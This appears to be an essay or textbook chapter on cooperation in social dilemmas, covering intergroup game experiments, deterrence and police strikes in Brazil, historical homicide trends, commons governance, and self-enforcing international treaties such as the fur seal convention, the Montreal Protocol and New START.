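Suppose two groups of three play a game in which each player starts with 5 coins and may give 2. A gift pays 1 coin to every member of the giver's group, including the giver, and takes 1 coin from every member of the other group. Giving leaves the giver 1 coin worse off, so a selfish player gives nothing. But the giver's group receives 3 coins for the 2 given, so the group does best if everyone in it gives. Each gift also costs the other group 3 coins. The table shows each player's final number of coins, with the row group's payoff first.

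| Intergroup prisoner's dilemma | Column group gives nothing | Column group gives |
|---|---|---|
| Row group gives nothing | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Row group gives | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Between the groups, this game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which giving counts as defection. If all six players give, each ends up with 3 coins instead of the 5 they would have if nobody gave, so the groups cooperate with each other when their members free ride. In 1994, Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef found that people gave markedly more in this game than in a comparable one with no rival group, so conflict between groups made people more willing to cooperate within them.

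People who give in this game could be trying to help their own group or to hurt the other. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated these motives by adding a second pool that helped the giver's group just as much but left the rival group alone. Players put almost everything they gave into this second pool. When group members could talk beforehand, they were more generous to each other but no more aggressive towards the other group.

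The experimenters had just created these groups. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) instead studied football fans and supporters of political parties. They too were generally reluctant to harm the other side, except when they objected to that side on moral grounds. Greater enmity made people less willing to help their rivals, but not more willing to hurt them.

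In real rivalries, people often have no way to help their own group without harming the other. In Jervis's security dilemma, the ships that protect one country's trade also threaten another country's trade, so citizens who pay for them out of loyalty can endanger a neighbour they do not hate.

### Did morality evolve for competition between groups?

In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues that moral emotions evolved to make people cooperate within their group, because cooperative groups outcompeted others. These emotions help with what Greene calls the problem of "me versus us", such as a herder's temptation to graze one more animal on the common pasture. They did not evolve to solve "us versus them", or conflict between groups, and they can make it worse.

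Greene imagines several tribes living around a forest, each with its own rules for herding. One shares its animals, for example, and another divides the land into private plots. Each tribe's rules prevent overgrazing at home. When a fire clears the forest, they all move onto the new pasture and fight, because each feels that its own rules are right and that the others are cheating. Greene advises trusting gut feelings when self-interest conflicts with the group's interest, but setting them aside when groups disagree and asking which arrangement would make everyone's lives go best.

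The journalist Robert Wright, reviewing Greene's book in *The Atlantic*, objected that enemies usually share a basic idea of justice but disagree about the facts, such as who attacked first, because each side remembers its own grievances better. If so, agreeing on a common moral standard would settle few conflicts, since each side would apply it in its own favour. Greene's narrower claim, that the same emotion can restrain people within a group and worsen conflict with other groups, fits the experiments on guilt.

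The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles showed in 2007 how altruism and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together. People in their computer model are either altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and either hostile or tolerant towards others. Altruists help their group at a personal loss, and hostile people miss out on trade with other groups, so each trait alone is a disadvantage. But people who are both altruistic and hostile fight for their group. Groups with more fighters tend to win wars and replace the losers, which spreads both traits. The simulated populations tended to end up either with many warlike altruists and frequent wars, or with mostly selfish but tolerant people whose groups traded in peace.

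Whether human evolution followed the warlike path depends on how often early groups fought, and researchers disagree about that. In 2009, Bowles estimated from archaeological and ethnographic records that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths among hunter-gatherers. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 deadly incidents in 21 mobile foraging societies and concluded that most were personal killings or feuds. More than half of the incidents involved only one killer.

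### Trade, alliances and strangers abroad

Groups often cooperate, too. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner documented gift partnerships between distant camps of Ju/'hoansi foragers in the Kalahari. These partnerships gave families somewhere to go when food ran short. Alliances can also turn former enemies into partners. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but now share a currency and belong to the same military alliance. Even with an evolved tendency to favour their own group, people can change who belongs to it and gain from dealing with outsiders.

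In experiments between countries, people favour their compatriots but still cooperate plenty with foreigners. In 2021, Angelo Romano and colleagues reported a prisoner's dilemma experiment with 18,411 people in 42 countries. People cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, to a similar degree across countries. Unlike in the British experiment on accountability, this bias appeared whether choices were public or private, but Romano's participants were playing only for themselves.

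Some of the distrust between nations is mistaken. In 2016, Angela Dorrough and Andreas Glöckner ran prisoner's dilemmas between people from six countries who knew only each other's nationality. The strongest influence on whether players cooperated was how much cooperation they expected from the other person's nationality. People in different countries largely shared these expectations, but the nationalities they expected to cooperate more tended to cooperate less.

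## Laws and police: evidence from where they are introduced and where they vanish

Tax inspectors can deter a tax cheat whose victims never learn his name, which anger cannot do. If the authorities catch a defector with probability q and fine him F, his expected fine is qF. Exploiting a cooperator is no longer worthwhile once qF exceeds T − R, the gain from doing it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0, T − R is 2, so a fine of 5 with an even chance of detection is enough, because the expected fine is 2.5.

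| Fine of 5, detection half the time | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 5.5 |
| Row defects | 5.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

The fine also makes it safer to cooperate. Each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and knows that the other is in the same position. For this to hold, qF must also exceed P − S, what a player gains by defecting against a defector, which here is 2 as well. If the sucker's payoff were −3 instead of 0, the same fine would remove the temptation to exploit a cooperator but not the fear of being exploited, and the game would become a stag hunt.

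The economist Gary Becker built the modern theory of deterrence on this calculation in 1968. A heavier fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but only if the offender can pay it. If the police caught one defector in ten, the fine would have to exceed 20 to deter the crime, and someone who has made 8 from it may not have 20.

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for an enforcer in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote in exile during the English Civil War. He argued that when people have no common power over them, whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will keep theirs, and people attack each other out of fear as well as greed. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote, so he wanted everyone to hand the right to use force to a single sovereign.

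But someone has to pay for enforcement, and each citizen is better off if others pay instead. States address this by making taxes compulsory, so that the enforcer also punishes people who won't pay for enforcement. Similarly, when experimenters let players pay in advance into a fund for punishing free riders, the fund became established only if it was also used to punish those who hadn't paid into it.

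### Experiments with rules and enforcers

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim about covenants in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Groups of eight drew on a shared resource that lost value when they overused it. Some groups could talk once, some could pay to fine each other, and some could talk and then decide whether to adopt a system of fines. The results below are for players with 25 tokens to invest in each round.

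| Rules | Share of the maximum gain, after the cost of fines |
|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% |
| Fines, no talking | 9% |
| One discussion, no fines | 55% |
| One discussion, and the group adopts its own fines | 90% |

Communication without fines worked much better than Hobbes predicted. Fines without communication did worse than having neither, because players spent so much on fining each other. The last row needs some caution because groups decided for themselves whether to have fines, and those that adopted them may have been more cooperative to begin with.

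In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, 84 players chose in each of 30 rounds between a group that could punish and reward its members and one that could not. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, nearly everyone had joined it and was contributing almost everything, including people who had started as free riders in the other group. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 players, and the result met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories.

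In these experiments the players punished each other. A police force concentrates the power to punish, and people sometimes choose that arrangement. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players transfer their power to punish to someone else. Punishment by individuals failed to stop free riding, but groups that could transfer power sustained cooperation, because cooperators who disliked punishing gave their power to people willing to do it. Centralising punishment can also stop players from punishing generous contributors, which held back cooperation in Athens and Muscat. Such punishment almost vanished in an experiment by Fehr and a colleague when a judge decided whom to punish.

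Cooperation also depends on how the enforcer is chosen. In 2011, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman published a public goods experiment with more than 1,500 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. In some groups, a single monitor could fine the others. Farmers contributed more when they had elected the monitor than when the experimenters had picked one at random, so part of the effect came from the monitor's legitimacy, not just the threat of a fine.

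### Espírito Santo without police

Researchers can't remove the police from a city as an experiment, but they can study what happens when police strike. Each Brazilian state has a military police force, which patrols the streets and answers emergency calls, and a civil police force, which investigates crimes. The constitution forbids the military police to strike, but in February 2017 those in Espírito Santo, a coastal state north of Rio de Janeiro, struck for 22 days. In *Greves policiais*, Bachett and Caruso (2025) reconstruct what happened from news reports and interviews.

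On Friday 3 February, eight officers' wives blocked the gate of a police post in Serra, the state's most violent city, and demanded better pay. By the next morning relatives had blocked barracks across the state, and the officers inside could say that their families were keeping them from work. Only the civil police union was publishing figures on the killings at the time.

| Day | Homicides | Events |
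|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 6 | |
| Saturday 4 February | 8 | Blockades spread |
| Sunday 5 February | 17 | Most people's routines continue |
| Monday 6 February | 43 | Looting; buses stop; first soldiers arrive |
| Tuesday 7 February | 17 | Streets empty, schools and shops closed |
| Wednesday 8 February | 12 | The armed forces take command of policing |
| Thursday 9 February | 16 | Buses stop again after the murder of a union leader |
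| Tuesday 14 February | 5 | More than 1,000 officers back at work |

On the Monday, the police station that handles vehicle crime recorded 200 cases in 24 hours, and the morgue in the capital ran out of room. Shops hired guards, and residents of poorer districts organised their own patrols or relied on the militias and drug traffickers who already controlled the area. The government eventually sent 3,000 troops, who concentrated on wealthy and busy districts.

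The police had been off the streets since Saturday, but the collapse came on Monday. Bachett and Caruso argue that police deter crime mainly because people believe someone will come when they call, and that it took a weekend of unanswered calls and social media videos to break this belief. In the enforcement condition, q is therefore the value potential offenders expect, which can stay high for a while after the actual value has dropped to almost zero.

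Official totals for the whole strike range from 210 to 224 homicides. At the usual rate of six a day, there would have been 132 in 22 days, so there were roughly 80 or 90 extra deaths. The lack of patrols may not explain all of them. Residents of the outskirts of Vitória, the state capital, reported that death squads carried out executions from the Sunday night onwards, and some people suspected that the killers had links to the strikers. If so, some of the rise came from police officers' own actions rather than their absence.

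### What police strikes can prove

A rise in homicides across many police strikes is less likely to be a coincidence than a rise during one. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) compares daily homicides across Brazilian states during 29 military police strikes between 2000 and 2019. Homicides were 45 per cent above average during the strikes and about 65 per cent above on the second and third days. They had not been rising beforehand, and the effect disappeared when Mancha repeated the analysis as if each strike had begun a month earlier. Traffic deaths did not rise, and neither did homicides during 194 strikes by the civil police, who do not patrol.

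Much of the killing was between gangs. When the military police of Ceará, in the north-east, went on strike in 2020, suspected gang members accounted for about 70 per cent of the additional deaths in the parts of Fortaleza that two gangs were fighting over. Mancha models two gangs that would both lose from a war but cannot trust each other to hold back. In the model, police patrols make attacking less worthwhile, and without them each gang attacks for fear that the other will do so first. A strike in the same state in 2011, when a single gang dominated the drug trade there, led to a smaller increase in killings.

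Estimates of the effect of police strikes vary widely. Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, found an average rise of only 16 per cent, but they used monthly figures, which dilute the effect of a week-long strike. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, compared the 2020 Ceará strike with a forecast based on earlier years and estimated a rise of 110 to 250 per cent.

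By contrast, *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) examined reported burglary, robbery, larceny and car theft in 11 American cities and found no significant or systematic effect of strikes. Reported crime is a poor measure when there may be nobody to take the report, a problem Mancha avoided by using death records from the health ministry. But the American result may also be real, since strikes do less damage when some officers still answer emergencies, and most of those cities had nothing like Fortaleza's gang war. A sudden strike in a violent place shows what happens when deterrence collapses, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a peaceful place added or removed a few officers.

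Evidence from the introduction of police supports the same conclusion as the Brazilian strikes. Ceará created a militarised motorcycle squad, RAIO, and extended it across the state. Mancha, Weintraub and Monteiro (2025), in *A New Path to Police Reform?*, found that it sharply reduced homicides and property crimes. Arrests also fell, so the squad probably worked by deterring crime rather than by jailing more criminals.

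### The fall in European homicide

The long-run question is whether the growth of the state made Europe less violent. In 1278, royal justices in London recorded 145 killings from the previous 25 years, most of which began as quarrels. The city had perhaps 40,000 inhabitants, so the annual rate was about 15 killings per 100,000 people. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines about 390 such local estimates with modern national statistics.

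| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year in western Europe |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

Modern surgery would have saved many medieval victims, but it can't explain most of the fall in homicide, because doctors could do little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, and most of the fall had happened by then. Other errors make the decline look smaller than it was. In early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten brought a suspect to court, so the rates historians calculate from old court records may be far too low.

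Sceptical historians reply that researchers have favoured high medieval numbers. The homicide rate of 110 for fourteenth-century Oxford comes from four years of coroners' records. The historian who calculated it left out two years with fewer killings, judging their records incomplete. In Nuremberg, the estimate falls from 20 to about 7.5 if years with no recorded homicides are included. England has almost no usable records between about 1350 and 1559. These objections seriously weaken the medieval averages, but they matter less for later centuries in places with good records, such as Kent, where homicide indictments fell roughly tenfold between 1560 and the late twentieth century.

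The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that the state and trade together reduced violence. As rulers monopolised force and people came to depend on strangers for their living, people had more to lose from violence, and self-control became a habit. Eisner finds that killings among the elite fell disproportionately, which fits the idea that kings and courts replaced noblemen's private revenge.

The timing fits less well. Homicide fell early in the Netherlands, a loose federation of provinces from the 1580s. London got its Metropolitan Police in 1829, when the English rate was already down to about 2. Modern policing therefore cannot have caused most of the decline, though courts may have helped. In an earlier article, *Modernization, Self-Control and Lethal Violence* (2001), Eisner argued that schools, religious reform movements and the discipline of manufacturing work also spread self-control.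 English homicide later rose from 0.7 in the third quarter of the twentieth century to 1.2 in the fourth, without any weakening of the state that would explain it.

The historian Randolph Roth puts more weight on whether people accept their government than on how strong it is. In *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, 2024), he argues that successful nation building is the key to low homicide rates among unrelated adults. In *The ultimate causes of various kinds of homicide* (Rorotoko, 2010), he reported a persistent correlation between trust in government and low homicide in the histories of dozens of nations. Peace at home could also make people trust their government, so the correlation does not show which causes the other. Roth's idea does fit the way the Ugandan farmers responded to monitors they had elected. The state probably contributed to Europe's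 decline in homicide, but nobody has a convincing estimate of how much. Eisner notes that scholars devised most of the explanations after the fact, to fit a decline they already knew about.

### Governing a commons without the state

Hobbes and Hardin assumed that people in a social dilemma need an authority above them to enforce the rules. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) collected cases in which people had managed without one. One was Törbel, a Swiss Alpine village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its families owned their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately but shared the high summer pastures, forests and irrigation channels.

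In 1483 the villagers of Törbel signed an agreement regulating their common land and barring outsiders who bought property in the village from using it. A rule dating from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Hay came from private meadows, so a family's own land limited how many cows it could send. A local official counted the cows when they went up, fined anyone who had sent too many and kept half of each fine. Cattle owners voted on the rules and elected the officials who ran the pasture. The pasture stayed productive for centuries.

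Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like this one and from others that failed. A lasting commons has clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and its rules suit local conditions. Most users can help change those rules. The people who monitor the commons are users or answer to them. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences, and users have a cheap local way to settle disputes. Higher authorities respect the community's right to organise, and large systems are built in layers from smaller ones. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found the principles well supported on the whole.

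Törbel had rules, inspections and fines, but no outside enforcer. In the terms used above, its q was close to 1, because cows on a mountain path are easy to count. Self-enforcement worked in a village where everyone knew everyone and families expected their grandchildren to graze the same pasture. Ostrom's seventh principle also partly supports Hobbes, since a community can hardly run its own commons if a government or a stronger neighbour may seize it.

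### Who restrains the enforcer?

An enforcer strong enough to punish any defector could also rob people who cooperate. In the first table of this section, each player earns 6 under the law and 2 when both defect without it. A ruler could take almost 4 from each player and still leave them slightly better off than in Hobbes's state of nature. John Locke objected in 1689 that accepting such a bargain would be like guarding against polecats and foxes but letting lions eat you.

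Olson explained why a ruler might limit what he steals. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a stationary bandit expects to tax the same people next year, so he leaves them enough to keep producing and protects them from other thieves. *From Drug Lords to Police State* applies this idea to criminal groups that police, judge and tax poor neighbourhoods, and argues that the local economy suffers for a time when the state drives them out. Pantaleão (2025), in *Peace Dividends*, finds that a large Brazilian gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital, can even promote economic development where the state fails to provide order. But a ruler's self-interest doesn't protect people he wants to be rid of. Eisner's average homicide rate for Germany and Switzerland between 1925 and 1949 is 1.4 per 100,000, which excludes the roughly six million Jews whom the German state and its collaborators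 murdered in those years.

Smaller abuses can start with how enforcers are paid. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders earned money by punishing, the people they punished went on to contribute less. Those people could no longer take a fine as a sign that they had done wrong, since the punisher might just want the money. In a Liberian experiment that *Punishment* describes, leaders' punishments increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee. Törbel's official kept half of every fine, but he had little room for abuse because anyone could recount the cows and the owners chose who held office.

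James Madison wrote in 1788 that a government must first be able to control the governed and that its framers must then "oblige it to control itself". Elections, independent courts and a free press help restrain governments. So does a ruler's need for officers who might refuse an order, though that check would weaken if machines replaced them. Someone has to enforce each of these restraints. In Espírito Santo, the governor accused the police of kidnapping the public's rights and demanding a ransom, and the state opened cases against 703 officers for revolt. Brazil's constitution bans military police from striking, but they have done so about 30 times since 2000. According to Mancha, most strikers escape punishment, partly because it is hard to identify who took part and partly because governments grant pardons to get the police back on the streets.

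## Agreements between states that have no police above them

Brazil can at least prosecute police officers who strike illegally, but nobody can prosecute a state. The International Court of Justice can press governments to keep their treaties, but it has no police or army to make them comply, and any state can refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw after giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) builds a theory of treaties on this fact. In this theory, a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating, given how the others will respond.

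In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep two players cooperating. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that states often can't rely on this threat, because punishing a cheat usually hurts the punisher too and states can renegotiate. After a breach, the injured parties may prefer to forgive the cheat and start again, and a state that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Two states can still sustain full cooperation with punishments they would carry out, but three or more may not be able to.

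Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that three countries can be too many to cooperate on some problems, while even 200 are few enough on others. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each of 100 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, that each cut brings a benefit of 4 to every country, and that treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members will cut their pollution because each cut costs 10 and brings them 12 in total, but two members will not because each cut would bring them only 8.

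With three members, each gains 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting and the leaver loses that gain, so all three stay. A fourth country gets 12 by staying out and 16 − 10 = 6 by joining, so it stays out. The same reasoning gives the size of the treaty when the benefits are smaller.

| Benefit of one country's cut to every country | Countries that join | Gain to each country if all 100 cut |
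|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 91 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 390 |

Cooperation between states is hardest to sustain when its benefits are largest. If a country leaves an agreement, the remaining members could punish it by abandoning their own cuts. When the benefits are large, doing so would hurt them badly, so they keep cutting and the country that left goes unpunished. Negotiators can increase cooperation by paying countries to take part or penalizing those that stay out.

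### The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention

Northern fur seals feed in the open sea and breed on a few islands, which in 1911 belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. On land, hunters could kill young males without shrinking the herd, because one bull mates with dozens of females. At sea, they could not tell the sexes apart, killed mostly females and lost many carcasses that sank. But if a Canadian or Japanese crew spared a seal, another crew might take it. The herd on the Pribilof Islands in Alaska fell from around two million in the 1860s to fewer than 250,000. The decline also reduced the US government's substantial royalties from sealskins, according to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the American oceans agency NOAA.

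In 1893, international arbitrators rejected the United States' claim that it could protect fur seals beyond its own waters. Four years later, the United States, Russia and Japan signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. It could take effect only if Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations, also joined, and Britain refused.

In 1911 the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia signed a treaty that banned sealing at sea north of the 30th parallel and compensated Canada and Japan, whose sealers had to stop. The treaty allowed the seizure of ships that broke the ban, according to The New Zealand Gazette's *Fur Seal Convention Text*. The United States and Russia each gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent of the skins they took on land, and Japan gave each of the other three 10 per cent of its smaller catch. Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for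 the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan against their future skins.

Cheating was hard to hide because sealing ships spent weeks in known waters. The members also refused to import any skin from these herds that lacked an official mark, which kept cheats and outsiders from selling in London, the main market. The United States gave up 30 per cent of its annual catch, but the herd grew to well over a million by 1940. Japan, which complained that seals ate its fish, gave notice of withdrawal on 23 October 1940, according to UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* (1911). In 1957, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a similar treaty.

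### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned new battleships, largely because the others did. In 1921, Japan spent almost a third of its government budget on its navy. That November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 ships they had built, started or planned, almost 1.9 million tons in all.

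The treaty of February 1922 also included France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed not to start building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would accept 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which reduced the danger to Japan of having a smaller fleet.

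The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them for battleships, which took years to build in a few well-known shipyards. If one power had started an illegal ship, the others could have started their own before it was ready. Smaller breaches were easier to hide. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, but the British discovered this only when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

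The five powers stopped racing to build battleships for more than a decade. They competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. That race lasted until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on further limits in 1930. By 1934 the Japanese naval officers who demanded equality had won the argument at home. They preferred an open race to a permanently smaller fleet, so the situation was closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma. That December Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, which ended two years later.

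### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy them cheaply. So the United States gave up very little when it signed the 1972 convention, which bans countries from developing, making or keeping such weapons.

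Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was very hard to detect. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the convention allows work on protective measures. The convention also created no body to carry out inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

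The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian network of laboratories and factories that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The outside world learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Researchers then visited Sverdlovsk and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

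The formula for repeated games shows how much such a delay matters. Suppose a government plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0, and gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Retaliation deters it from cheating only if discovery takes ten years or less. Biopreparat operated for about sixteen years before Pasechnik defected. Even then the Soviet Union faced no retaliation in kind, because the United States didn't want biological weapons.

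The lack of inspection also fed Soviet suspicion. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Proposals for an AI agreement raise a similar problem, because the same computers can do both permitted and forbidden work.

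### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators and spray cans once relied on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Each country kept the full benefit of using these cheap gases, while everyone shared the damage. In September 1987, two dozen countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the science became clearer and substitutes improved, they banned CFCs completely, from 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poor ones.

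Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. In the earlier example of 100 countries, each country's cut costs it 10 and brings every country 4, so its own cut costs it a net 6. The trade rule can be added to the example by assuming that members do not trade with outsiders and that each lost trading partner costs a country 0.2. If 50 of the other 99 countries have joined, a newcomer gains almost nothing in trade by joining. If 65 have joined, joining leaves it with 65 trading partners instead of 34, a gain of 6.2, which exceeds the net cost of its cut. Joining is now a stag hunt with many players, in which a country does better by joining only if enough others have joined.

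Trade bans can hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt the threat. Barrett argues that this threat was credible because members did not want CFC production to move to countries outside the treaty, which would have undone their cuts and cost them business. Members never had to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, though the protocol allowed for it. The trade measures may have broken international trade rules, but when Barrett was writing in 1999, nobody had complained about them to the World Trade Organization.

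Poor countries had done little of the damage and objected to paying for substitutes. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the poor countries' extra costs, and China and India then joined. Barrett notes that such payments don't remove the problem of enforcement, because someone still has to make the rich countries pay.

In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for phasing out CFCs. Other members offered it money and warned that they might restrict its trade, and Russia closed its last CFC factories in 2000. Scientists can check for cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities raided factories, and emissions soon fell.

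Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Why three treaties worked better than the fourth

| Treaty | Parties | How others could see cheating | What made cooperation cheaper | Penalty for cheats or outsiders |
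|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | 4 | Ships at sea, unmarked skins | Shares of the catch | Seizure, loss of trade |
| Battleships | 5 | Shipyards | Limits on Pacific bases | Rivals resume building |
| Biological weapons | Dozens, later most states | Defectors, accidents | Little | None in practice |
| CFCs | 24, later all states | Air samples, few producers | Substitutes, a fund | Loss of trade |

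Having few parties helped the treaties on seals and battleships, but the Montreal Protocol succeeded with every country in the world. It helped its negotiators that a handful of chemical companies made most of the CFCs. The biological weapons treaty differs most clearly from the other three in that a party could cheat unseen for longer and faced no penalty. Four treaties are too few to tell which difference mattered more, especially since a penalty is useless if nobody knows who cheated.

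Payments and substitutes made cooperation cheaper, but they do not replace a penalty. A country that receives a share of the sealskins has a reason to comply only if it would lose that share by cheating. Members could punish a cheater by withholding skins or refusing to trade, without a court's permission, and they lost little by doing so. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, concludes that states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate. A good treaty can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, as the CFC trade ban did.

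A comparable trade ban would be harder to use against climate change. Almost every product causes some greenhouse gas emissions, so the ban would have to cover most world trade, and customs officers could hardly work out the emissions behind each item. Barrett criticised the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol for arguing over targets before asking what they could enforce.

### Do treaties change what states do?

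The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes observed in 1993 that states nearly always keep their treaties, though few treaties include penalties. They concluded that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill, so help works better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in 1996 that states may comply because their treaties require so little of them, just as almost every driver would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour. They proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger penalties.

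The Montreal Protocol gives their objection some support. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths over many decades, at roughly $1.4 trillion even if no other country made cuts. On these figures, the United States had good reason to act without a treaty. But the treaty brought in countries with much weaker reasons to act alone, and other countries' cuts more than doubled the estimated benefit to Americans.

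The other treaties required at least some of their parties to change what they were doing. Canada and Japan stopped hunting seals at sea, though Canada's fleet was already shrinking. The US Congress might never have paid for all the battleships that Hughes gave up, but the navy sank one, the *Washington*, when it was three-quarters finished. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then did what it would have done without the treaty, so other states could not infer its plans from its signature.

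Barrett thinks both sides of the dispute overlook the decision to join. A state that may leave a treaty has to comply only while it remains a member, so a penalty strong enough to keep it in will also deter smaller breaches. If the threat works, members never need to carry it out, so a good record of compliance does not show that penalties are unnecessary. But he agrees with much of what Downs and his colleagues argue. When countries cannot credibly threaten harsh penalties, they may all sign a treaty that requires too little of them and comply with it perfectly.

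Statistics can help only if they separate a treaty's effect from existing differences between states that sign it and states that don't. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad restricted them less. In 2005, Jana von Stein argued that most of this difference reflected which governments accepted the rule rather than the rule's effect. A 2022 review of 224 studies by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed to help. This finding is also only suggestive, because states choose which treaties include penalties, but it supports Downs more than Chayes.

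### Nuclear weapons after New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 74 per cent below the limit in a 1991 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side could also deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers.

The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons (Arizona Public Radio, 2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. Even so, American officials judged that Russia had not breached the limits on a large scale, though it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.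 The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says they based this on satellites and other intelligence. The limits therefore outlasted the inspections, probably because each side knew that the other could respond by adding warheads.

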